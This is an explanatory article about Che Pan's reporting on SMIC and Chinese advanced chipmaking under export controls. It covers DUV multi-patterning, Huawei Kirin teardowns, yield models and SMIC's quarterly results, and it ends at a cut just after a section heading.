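# Che Pan's reporting on SMIC and advanced chipmaking in China under sanctions

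## Who is Che Pan, and what background does the reporting on SMIC assume?

Che Pan is a technology reporter in Beijing who covers China's semiconductor industry. He wrote for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, from 2020 to early 2025, and has written for the Reuters news agency since at least May 2025. Much of his work is about Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC), a Shanghai company and China's largest contract chipmaker. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have tried to keep SMIC from making the most advanced chips, which run AI models and expensive phones. Che has repeatedly covered whether SMIC can make them anyway, and in what numbers.

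According to the biography in his author feed at the newspaper, Che covered China's economy before 2020 at Caixin, a Chinese business news group, and holds a master's degree in financial regulation and risk management from Sciences Po in Paris. By the end of 2024, his title at the newspaper was senior reporter. He covered memory-chip makers, chip-design software and start-ups preparing to sell shares, and co-wrote an article with Xinmei Shen about a luxury sports car from Xiaomi. The last article in the feed, from 30 January 2025, is about ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory-chip maker.

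He had a Reuters byline by 8 May 2025, when *Chipmaker SMIC reports 161% surge in first quarter profit* (Che and Goh, 2025) gave SMIC's profit and revenue and compared both with analysts' forecasts in three sentences. Agency stories on company results are often that brief. They are written for readers who already know what SMIC makes, what it cannot buy, and why.

### How a foundry makes a chip

SMIC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 8 or 12 inches across, and builds a grid of identical circuits on it. It then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. SMIC reports its capacity in 8-inch-equivalent wafers, so a 12-inch wafer, which has 2.25 times the area, counts as 2.25 wafers.

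Some dies fail because of a stray particle or a misaligned layer. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it depends heavily on die size. In the simplest model, defects land at random with an average density D per square centimetre, and the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−AD). If D is 0.2, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of about 82%, and an AI chip of six square centimetres has a yield of about 30%. These illustrative figures show why a foundry can do reasonably well with phone chips and still struggle with large AI chips on the same production line. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same whatever the yield, so each working die costs more when yield is low.

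A node, such as 7nm or 5nm, is a label for a generation of chipmaking process. The number once referred to a length on the transistor, but it no longer measures any single feature on the chip. Each company picks its own labels, so one foundry's 7nm may differ from another's. Generally, a smaller number means more transistors in the same area and a chip that runs faster or uses less power.

Much of that density comes down to lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The machine projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. How fine the image can be follows a standard formula:

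half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and is very hard to reduce below about 0.28.

The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines relevant here use 193nm light. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. The formula then gives a half-pitch of about 40nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm light, so even with a smaller NA of 0.33, the same k₁ gives a half-pitch of about 11nm. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. A foundry without them can still get below 40nm by multi-patterning, which builds up one layer of fine lines in several processing steps. Each extra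 step takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

### The restrictions

Governments have cut SMIC off from this equipment in stages. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China, and the block has held since. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the Netherlands now also requires licences for some of the more advanced immersion DUV machines, and Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

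In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Anyone selling US technology to a listed company needs a licence, and the department said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only to make chips of 10nm and below.

In *SMIC urges China's chipmakers to embrace advanced packaging*, published early in 2021, Che reported remarks by Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry. SMIC had recruited Chiang as vice-chairman the month it went on the blacklist, after what Chiang called a "nightmare" at a failed chip factory in Wuhan. Chiang advised Chinese chipmakers to make up for less advanced nodes with advanced packaging, which joins several dies closely enough that they work almost as one chip. This fits more transistors into the finished product without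 shrinking them.

Che reported Chiang's remarks secondhand. Chiang made them at a closed-door conference, the trade website Moore News published them, and SMIC did not immediately reply when Che asked about them. Che wrote that they "could signal a shift in focus" at SMIC. Che was right to hedge, because Chiang left the company that November and later teardowns of its chips showed that SMIC had also kept pursuing smaller nodes.

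In October 2022 the US moved from blacklisting companies to restricting US equipment for any Chinese plant making chips past certain thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* puts these at 16/14nm for logic chips (processors), 18nm for working memory and 128 layers for flash storage. The rules also stopped Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China. A revision in October 2023 tightened the limits on AI chips and extended them to more countries to prevent Chinese companies from buying the chips through subsidiaries abroad.

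The next package came on 2 December 2024. As Che reported that week, it covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three categories of software, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. It also introduced the first controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. Che called the package "the third escalation in three years", evidently counting from October 2022 and leaving out SMIC's own blacklisting.

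Policy since then has been less steady. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, presented the new rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

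US rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries now have fewer ways to show this when the US government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. That will probably make foreign foundries even warier of Chinese customers. If so, more Chinese designers will have to wait for capacity at SMIC, whose access to chipmaking equipment the US also restricts.

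Congress may also tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would ban all sales of immersion DUV machines to China, and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists all of SMIC's factories among those facing tighter restrictions. Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, adds that the bill would end servicing and give allied countries 150 days to show progress towards matching rules before Washington extended its controls to foreign machines containing US technology. The servicing ban could matter as much to SMIC as the sales ban, since lithography machines need constant maintenance and SMIC depends on the ones it already has. China buys most of its immersion machines from ASML and some from Nikon of Japan, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten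 chip tool export controls to China*.

The MATCH Act was not law in early December 2026, but it was gaining support in Washington. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had just called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act is very likely one of the three, because Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), a July article on the same plan, lists it as a topic.

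### Where Che's information comes from

SMIC seldom comments on its advanced processes, so Che has to rely on company disclosures, laboratory reports, analysts, and anonymous industry sources.

Disclosures are the most reliable of these, but often the least informative. On 8 November 2024, the day after SMIC posted record quarterly revenue, Che reported a remark by its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, that US restrictions on advanced nodes kept the company from taking full advantage of demand for AI chips. Zhao was on the record, and listed companies face penalties for misleading investors, though executives also have reasons to blame sanctions. Such statements rarely give details. In August 2026, *SMIC profit more than triples on AI-driven chip demand* (Che and Baptista, 2026) cited a stock exchange filing in which SMIC said that AI would keep driving demand and that the company would bring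 new production lines up to speed faster. SMIC did not tie either statement to a node, and old processes can make many of the chips in an AI server.

Filings can also be vague about personnel changes. When SMIC replaced its chairman, Gao Yonggang, in July 2023, it gave only "job adjustment" as the reason. Che wrote in *Tech war* that the reshuffle reflected Beijing's growing control over the company. He had some grounds for this, since a state investment fund had recommended the new chairman, Liu Xunfeng, for the board two months earlier. But this was Che's own interpretation, which he attributed to no source. Che writes news, not opinion, but his stories sometimes include interpretations like this one, and they deserve less weight than the filings reported alongside them.

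Teardowns provide some of the information that SMIC does not disclose. TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, buys finished products, takes them apart and examines the chips under microscopes. On 12 December 2024, Che reported the firm's finding that the processor in Huawei's new Mate 70 phones was "not a major redesign". A laboratory can gather this physical evidence without cooperation from Huawei or SMIC. It can identify the foundry that made a chip and measure how densely the transistors are packed, but it cannot determine what the chip cost to make or how many dies SMIC discarded for each working one. Teardowns also always lag behind current production because they examine products already on sale.

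Named analysts offer interpretations that readers can at least trace to a person. After TechInsights found dies from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, Che quoted Arisa Liu, a research fellow in Taiwan, on 27 October 2024 as saying that US sanctions "have proven to be porous". Readers can use Liu's name and employer to look up past forecasts and guess at leanings. But analysts outside the company have usually seen the same teardown and filings, so three who agree may amount to one piece of evidence.

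Che relies on unnamed sources for news that companies and governments are not ready to announce. On 8 November 2024 he reported, from a single source, that TSMC had told AI-chip customers in mainland China it would stop taking their orders at 7nm and below the following week. Four days later he and Wency Chen reported how Chinese design firms were coping with the halt. Readers cannot judge who the sources are or what they want. Plans also change, so a report can be right that a measure is coming but wrong about its details. On 28 November 2024 Che wrote, citing two people, that Washington was about to blacklist roughly 200 Chinese companies, but the list published the next Monday had 140. His sources may well have seen an earlier draft, since he reported on 6 December, again from unnamed people, that Washington had spared CXMT because Japan objected. Later that month sources told him to expect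 a new rule on worldwide AI chip shipments before the end of December, but it arrived in January, as the AI Diffusion Rule.

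## Can SMIC make 7nm and 5nm-class chips without EUV machines?

SMIC has been making 7nm-class chips without EUV machines since 2021, and by late 2025 it was on its third version of the process. It has not matched the 5nm process that TSMC was already using to make Huawei's phone chips in 2020. Che covered much of this progress, mostly by reporting what TechInsights found in its teardowns.

### How DUV machines reach 7nm

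In the half-pitch formula, the factor k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for a pattern of evenly spaced lines. Such a pattern splits the light into separate beams, and the lens must catch at least two of them to form an image. Finer lines push the beams further apart, and at k₁ = 0.25 two of them only just fit through opposite edges of the lens. For an immersion DUV machine that gives:

half-pitch = 0.25 × 193nm / 1.35 ≈ 36nm

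Chipmakers usually quote the full pitch, which is about 71nm here. Real machines come close to the limit. One of ASML's best DUV models has a resolution just below 38nm, according to Silicon UK's *China Touts 'Significant' Advances In Chipmaking Tools*.

The finest wires in a 7nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40nm, too fine for a single exposure. Foundries make them with self-aligned double patterning. The machine first prints a row of temporary ridges at a wider pitch. The foundry coats the ridges with a thin film, etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it stays only on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for each ridge, at half the original pitch. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges halves the pitch again, which is called quadruple patterning.

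SMIC calls its successive processes beyond 14nm N+1, N+2 and N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked out part of the N+3 recipe for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis by slicing through a Huawei phone processor. They measured its fins, the upright strips of silicon through which current flows in each transistor. Fins in the processor cores were about 32nm apart, with wider gaps between groups, and more than one printed pattern could have produced that spacing. The memory cells have a more complicated layout, which narrowed the options. A single printed pitch, halved twice, fitted both:

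128nm → 64nm → 32nm

The chip's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5nm. Double patterning could not have made them because it would have required printing at a 65nm pitch, below the 71nm limit. The wires' widths range from 21.5nm to 24nm, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as a sign of quadruple patterning. Cross-sections show how many times a foundry divided a pattern, but not the wavelength of the light it used. The main evidence that SMIC works without EUV is therefore the export ban. Quadruple patterning supports this conclusion, since a foundry with EUV machines would have little reason to use it at this pitch.

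All this is expensive because each round adds coating and etching steps. The walls also form closed loops around the old ridges, so the foundry needs further exposures to cut them into separate lines. Every cut has to line up with what is already on the wafer. Small losses also compound. If each of 20 extra steps spoiled 1% of the dies, 18% would be lost. According to Tom's Hardware, the wiring layers are especially risky because yield there can collapse once misalignment exceeds what the design tolerates.

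### The mining chip and the claim that SMIC was "on par"

The first public evidence that SMIC had made 7nm chips came in July 2022. The South China Morning Post reported in *China's top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say* that TechInsights had examined a chip from a cryptocurrency-mining machine and concluded that SMIC had made it on a 7nm process. Che's byline is not confirmed on this article or its August follow-up.

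SMIC had been producing this type of chip for a year without announcing it, and its financial reports still listed 14nm as its most advanced technology. Mining chips are easier to make on a new process because they repeat one small circuit many times and can work even if a few copies are faulty. The newspaper quoted Woz Ahmed, a consultant and former strategy chief at the British chip designer Imagination Technologies, who believed that 7nm was the theoretical limit for DUV and that "the yield and performance may not be great at that limit".

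That first article put SMIC one to two generations behind TSMC and Samsung. A few weeks later, the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough* placed SMIC "on par with Intel, TSMC and Samsung" in its headline. The second article drew on a new TechInsights note about standard cells, the small blocks from which designers build logic circuits. TechInsights found that SMIC's process, judged by its standard cells, could rival those of the leading foundries.

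The two statements are compatible, but the headline is misleading, and the July description is a better guide to SMIC's position. Small standard cells show that SMIC could pack 7nm circuits tightly, but not that it had caught up with companies that had moved on to newer processes. Samsung had already started 3nm production. TechInsights also noted that SMIC had gone from 14nm to 7nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung, but SMIC was following a path that others had already shown to work.

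### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

A phone processor was a much harder test, and SMIC passed it in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights used features on the die to identify SMIC as the maker of the phone's Kirin 9000s processor. Its first measurements placed the chip between SMIC's 14nm process and the 5nm chips it had examined from other foundries. After further measurements of the gates, fins and lower wiring, TechInsights concluded that the chip was 7nm and made with SMIC's N+2 process.

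The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm. SMIC's process was less dense, so Huawei had to fit its design into fewer transistors. It apparently did so partly by using fewer cores for AI tasks. Ahmad and Wagner count two in Huawei's N+2 phone chips and three in the TSMC version.

That autumn, Che and Iris Deng, a colleague in Shenzhen, looked at what would stop SMIC from going further. *For Chinese chip-making, lack of advanced lithography systems becomes a focal point* called access to lithography machines the main roadblock for China's chip industry. It quoted Li Jinxiang, deputy secretary general of a Chinese equipment makers' association, who had told a forum in August that "not a single chip-making production line in China" used a Chinese lithography system. Li added that most such systems were in academic research. Industry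 insiders told the reporters that China was unlikely to build advanced machines entirely by itself in the foreseeable future.

Li was well placed to know, and an industry association has little reason to disparage its members' products. Che and Deng also wrote, without citing a source, that Huawei's chips "likely push the boundaries" of what SMIC's existing equipment could achieve. That was too pessimistic, since SMIC later produced a denser process with the same class of machine. Che and Deng were more careful about volume, reporting that the US commerce secretary saw no evidence that China could make 7nm chips "at scale".

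### China's own lithography machines

Che wrote about the subject several times in 2024. Chinese suppliers were gaining ground in equipment other than lithography. In *China advances in chip tool self-sufficiency but lithography still a 'choke point'*, Che cited industry insiders who described an unwritten rule that Chinese-made tools should make up at least 70% of a production line. The head of the toolmaker AMEC thought China might reach basic self-sufficiency that summer.

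Later figures make both claims look optimistic. Che and Brenda Goh's Reuters article *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography* (2025) reported that Chinese suppliers won only 11.3% of the country's spending on wafer-processing equipment in 2024, up from 5.1% in 2020. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy IDC that China could supply less than 10% of the equipment needed for chips of 7nm and below. The 70% rule was clearly no guide to advanced production, though it may have referred to the number of machines rather than spending, or applied mainly to older nodes.

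In September 2024 China's industry ministry published a list of domestic tools that included a 193nm lithography machine with a resolution of 65nm and an overlay accuracy below 8nm. Overlay is how closely a machine aligns each layer with the one beneath, so the 8nm figure did not mean the machine could make 8nm chips. Che explained the difference in *China's chip-making sees steady progress with new tools* and reported that this overlay might be too loose for any multi-patterning. Analysts told Che that the figure probably described layers printed on the same machine, whereas modern factories often use several machines on one wafer, which makes alignment harder.

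For comparison, Silicon UK gives an overlay of 1.3nm for ASML's machine. In N+3 the gaps between the finest wires are about 10nm wide, so an error of 8nm could easily put a cut or a connection in the wrong place. The 65nm resolution also suggests that the Chinese machine used dry rather than immersion lithography.

On 12 September Che reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, had applied for a patent on an EUV light source and lithography equipment. SMEE filed the application in March 2023, and officials were still examining it. The application shows that SMEE has worked on EUV, but not that it has a machine. Four days later Che wrote that the Netherlands was banning ASML from servicing some immersion machines in China, which industry insiders expected to cause production problems. Silicon UK, however, reports that the rule requires ASML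 to get a licence before servicing machines or selling spare parts.

By 2026 China had probably moved beyond dry machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun manufacturing immersion DUV machines, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. If they are right, this is the most important advance so far, because SMIC uses immersion machines to make its 7nm-class chips. But manufacturing the machines doesn't show that they match ASML's overlay accuracy, and nothing yet confirms that SMIC uses them to make advanced chips.

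A Chinese EUV machine is further off. The technology site Notebookcheck, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that Chinese researchers had built a working prototype by reverse-engineering Western technology and began testing it in early 2025. A production machine would also have to run reliably for months and process wafers quickly enough to be worth using.

SMIC aims to make its chips entirely with Chinese equipment, and Chinese chipmakers are willing to give up some quality and efficiency in the short term to do so, according to sources cited in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Lithography machines will likely be the last of this equipment that China can supply itself. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls lithography the "most stubborn bottleneck" in China's chip equipment industry.

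### The 5nm rumours

Huawei launched the Mate 70 in November 2024. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* identified the processor as the Kirin 9020, which SMIC had made on the same N+2 process as its predecessor. Huawei had rearranged the circuits, but the smallest features were the same size. The processor was therefore not the 5nm chip that had been rumoured before the launch.

Che's article on this teardown treated the result as a sign that Huawei was still struggling with sanctions, and the evidence supported that reading. Alexandra Noguera, an analyst at TechInsights, told Fortune (2024) that the chip would be "slower, burn more power, and have lower yield" than one designed in 2019 for TSMC's 7nm process with EUV. Noguera still expected it to outperform Huawei's chip from the year before, so better design was making up for some of the process's shortcomings.

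The rumours returned in May 2025 with a Huawei laptop, the MateBook Fold, and this time they appeared in TechInsights' own commentary. *Huawei announces 5nm* (Hutcheson, 2025), a column by the firm's vice-chair, treated 5nm as something Huawei had achieved slightly ahead of schedule, while asking how close it was to Western 5nm. Three weeks later, the firm's analysis of the laptop's processor, *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (TechInsights, 2025), found that the chip was again made with N+2. The firm's laboratory findings deserve more trust than its commentary, and journalists who cite "TechInsights" should check which of the two they are citing.

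SMIC's N+3 process appeared at the end of 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. That June, TechInsights had used "N+3" and "5nm" interchangeably. After measuring the chip, it described the process in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology, still well short of commercial 5nm.

In the Reuters story on this finding, *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip*, Che, Goh and Kaur (2025) led with the point that the improved process was still behind TSMC and Samsung, and quoted TechInsights' judgement that N+3 was "substantially less scaled" than the two companies' 5nm processes. Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) emphasised "incremental but meaningful scaling". Both were accurate, but someone who read only one could misjudge SMIC's progress.

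### How close N+3 comes to 5nm

SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements in June 2026. For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner also took apart a cheap phone chip made on N6, a TSMC process that belongs to the 7nm family but uses EUV. In the table, gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. Cell height is the height of a standard cell. Some N+2 figures are calculated from percentage changes Ahmad and Wagner give, and the N+2 density is a rough estimate from the cell dimensions.

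| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Pitch of the finest wires | 40nm | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 is therefore about 5% denser than N6, entirely because its cells are shorter. SMIC shortened them partly by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the gate instead of beside it, which TSMC did not do on N6. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their values are approximate because they measured only a handful of cross-sections. Their overall finding agrees with that of TechInsights, a SemiAnalysis competitor with no obvious reason to support its conclusions.

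The finest wires on N+3 are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, which have a pitch of 36nm. SemiAnalysis put this in its headline and then conceded that the number was cherry-picked. Intel's process is far denser overall, and its signal wires can be further apart because it supplies power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for them on the front. The "on par" headline of 2022 had the same weakness of judging a whole process by one measurement.

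SMIC still falls short of 5nm. Ahmad and Wagner's estimates imply that TSMC's first 5nm process has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+3 has roughly 18% fewer. The gap in speed is larger. The main core in Apple's M1, a 5nm laptop chip from 2020, is 57% faster on whole-number calculations than the Kirin 9030 Pro's best core at about the same power, though some of that difference comes from Apple's design rather than TSMC's process.

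SMIC could probably reach the density of 5nm without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner describe a hypothetical N+4 that would do this by shrinking the cells to 198nm and the gate pitch to 54nm. The pitch of one wiring layer would also have to shrink from 40nm to about 35nm. Double patterning can only reach roughly 36nm, so SMIC would need quadruple patterning for that layer as well. They consider each step plausible on its own, but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. No teardown has yet found such a process in a product.

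Huawei has meanwhile found another way to improve its chips. The Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, stacks layers of logic circuits, according to People's Daily Online's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The reviewers Geekerwan also found a stacked design when they took the chip apart, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. This design is close to the advanced packaging that Chiang Shang-yi recommended in 2021.

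Chinese state media put the new chip's density at 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from about 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years*. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, which lists the older chip's process at only 113 million. Stacking two full layers would double the density without changing the process, so an increase of about half is no evidence that SMIC has reached 5nm.

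### What happens if the teardowns stop

In October 2025 China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, which the government uses to restrict foreign companies' business with China. Che and colleagues mentioned this at the end of their story on the Kirin 9030. TechInsights still published its N+3 findings two months later, then reconstructed the manufacturing steps in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

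A laboratory can buy a phone through a reseller anywhere, so Beijing would struggle to stop the firm from getting them. The listing may do more harm by giving people at Chinese companies a stronger reason not to talk to the firm's analysts. SemiAnalysis gives reporters a second laboratory to check against, though it also sells its research and benefits from striking headlines. Both can get phones more easily than AI processors, which mostly go straight to data centres.

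## How many working advanced chips can SMIC produce?

SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm output or yield, so every estimate comes from outside the company. A teardown can show that SMIC made a 7nm-class chip, but not how many it made. The most useful public figure suggests that China was processing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026, probably nearly all of them at SMIC. That would be enough for tens of millions of phone chips a year, even at a poor yield. The number of large AI chips is much harder to estimate because it depends heavily on yield.

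### The dispute over "at scale"

As soon as people learned of SMIC's 7nm process, they doubted how many chips it could produce. In July 2022 the consultant Woz Ahmed warned, in the article about the mining chip, that yield might suffer with DUV pushed to its limit. TechInsights wrote in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that it expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited". Both were reasoning from the difficulty of making 7nm chips without EUV, and neither cited production data.

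The phrase "at scale" comes from Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, who was visiting China when Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. At a hearing a few weeks later, on 19 September 2023, Congressman Darrell Issa told her that the timing "wasn't an accident". Raimondo admitted the phone had upset her, according to the transcript, *Chips on the Table* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2024). She said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She did not say how many chips would count as "at scale".

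In a report that December, the House Foreign Affairs Committee criticised Raimondo's department over its export controls and stated that SMIC "is producing 7 nanometer chips", according to VOA (2023). Both statements could be true, since a foundry can produce a chip without producing many. Each side also had an interest in its own emphasis, since Raimondo was defending the controls and the committee was arguing that they had failed.

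Raimondo's statement now looks wrong for phone chips. In the Bloomberg story *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product*, Gao and Wu (2024) reported that Huawei's sales had grown for seven quarters in a row on strong demand for the Mate 60 Pro. They also cited a person familiar with Huawei's business who said it needed tens of millions of its own phone processors every year. By August 2026 Che and Baptista were describing SMIC as the only Chinese foundry able to "mass-produce" processors at 7nm. They gave no source or quantity, but a process that has supplied several generations of flagship phones is in mass production in the ordinary sense of the term. Whether SMIC can also make large AI chips at scale depends on yield.

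### What outsiders know about yield

Most accounts of SMIC's 7nm yield give no number. An unnamed source told Gao and Wu in November 2024 that poor yield and reliability problems had plagued SMIC's 7nm lines, and that Huawei had little guarantee of getting enough chips in the coming years. Another said that engineers on at least one trial line in China had replaced Chinese tools with foreign ones to keep output reasonable. In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed analysts, that SMIC's 7nm yields "have remained weak".

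The newer N+3 process probably has a lower yield than N+2, at least for now, because foundries usually find and remove sources of defects as a process matures. After its teardown of the Kirin 9030, TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that N+3 was good enough for a phone chip but would not be viable for data-centre chips. It expected low yields because those chips are much larger. This was a forecast, because a teardown cannot measure yield when a finished phone contains only chips that passed their tests.

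One of the few numbers in circulation, a 60–70% yield at SMIC, is a rumour from a Chinese tipster. Wccftech, a technology site, reported the claim but advised readers to take it "with a truckload of salt". A second tipster, citing an undisclosed source in China, accused the first of making it up.

Together, these accounts make it likely that SMIC's yields are lower than those of foundries with EUV machines, but they don't show how much lower. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a yield "weak".

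### Why die size matters so much

Even a reliable yield figure would mean little without the size of the chip, because larger chips have lower yields at the same defect density. In the model from earlier, yield = e^(−AD) for a die of area A and defect density D.

The table applies the model to three chips: the mining chip from 2022, which measured 19.3mm² according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022); the 107mm² processor in the Mate 60 Pro; and a hypothetical 665mm² AI die, about 80 of which would fit on a 12-inch wafer. The defect densities are illustrative, since nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the real ones.

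| Defects per cm² | Mining chip yield | Phone chip yield | AI chip yield | Working AI chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 51% | 41 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 81% | 26% | 21 |
| 0.4 | 93% | 65% | 7% | 6 |
| 0.65 | 88% | 50% | 1% | 1 |

The mining chip works well in every row, so its existence revealed almost nothing about yield. The phone chip is a better test. The AI die has 6.2 times its area, so the model gives:

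AI chip yield = (phone chip yield)^6.2

If half the phone chips work, the AI chip yield is 0.5^6.2, or about 1%. The rumoured 60–70% yield would be excellent for an AI chip, but if the figure is for a phone chip, it implies an AI chip yield of only 4–11%.

The simple model is probably too harsh on large dies. It assumes that defects land independently, whereas real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on one die do no more harm than one, so clustering leaves more of the other dies intact. A common refinement adds a parameter, α, which is smaller when defects cluster more:

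yield = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

With α = 2, a phone yield of 50% corresponds to an AI yield of about 8% instead of 1%. Designers can also include spare circuits, or switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the die as a slower model. But neither formula covers misaligned layers, which can spoil many dies at once, or chips that work but run too slowly to sell.

### What SMIC's results reveal

SMIC's quarterly results are the main source of hard numbers, and Che has covered them regularly for Reuters. Che and Brenda Goh wrote *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* (2025). Che and Eduardo Baptista covered the first quarter of 2026 in *China's SMIC says foreign clients shifting orders back to China* (2026) and the second in their August article. Figures for the third quarter come from *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng. All wafers in the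 table are 8-inch equivalents, and the capacity for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the growth rate SMIC gave for the second.

| Quarter | Monthly capacity | Utilisation | Wafers shipped in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.02 million | 95.8% | 2.5 million |
| Q1 2026 | about 1.08 million | 93% | 2.5 million |
| Q2 2026 | 1.10 million | 93.7% | 2.9 million |
| Q3 2026 | 1.12 million | 97.3% | 3.0 million |

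SMIC is growing and almost fully booked. It added monthly capacity for 9,000 12-inch wafers in the first quarter of 2026 and another 8,000 in the second. It spent $3.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the first half of the year, up from $3.3 billion a year earlier.

These totals combine every process SMIC runs, so they can't show how many 7nm chips it makes. According to TrendForce, 23% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 came from 8-inch wafers, which foundries do not use for 7nm chips. The other 77% came from 12-inch wafers, which SMIC uses for both 7nm and older processes.

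Explanations for SMIC's growth also suggest that it comes mainly from older processes. In November 2024, Che attributed SMIC's record revenue to demand for "legacy chips", such as those in electric cars. In May 2026, the co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that overseas customers were moving orders to China because foreign foundries had switched capacity to AI products. That August, Che and Baptista reported that Zhao attributed the rise in shipments mainly to AI-driven demand for chips other than CPUs and GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in a data centre. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Zhao gave a similar explanation for the third quarter, naming controllers, specialised memory and BCD chips, which manage electrical power.

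Utilisation doesn't indicate yield either. SMIC calculates it by dividing the number of wafers it produces by its estimated capacity, so a wafer with one working die counts as much as a wafer with hundreds. Utilisation can also change for reasons unrelated to advanced chips. Zhao attributed the dip in early 2026 partly to phone makers cutting orders because they feared a memory shortage, and partly to new factories adding capacity before they were full.

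Profit has the same limitation, because foundries usually charge by the wafer, so a customer such as Huawei may bear much of the cost of bad dies. ifeng calculated that SMIC's average revenue per wafer was about $1,008 in the third quarter of 2026, up about 11% in a year. That comes to roughly $2,270 for a 12-inch wafer. A 7nm wafer almost certainly sells for several times as much, so advanced chips must account for a larger share of SMIC's revenue than of its wafers. But the average could have risen because SMIC sold more advanced wafers or charged more for older types, and Zhao has confirmed that it raised prices in 2026.

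### How many of the wafers are advanced

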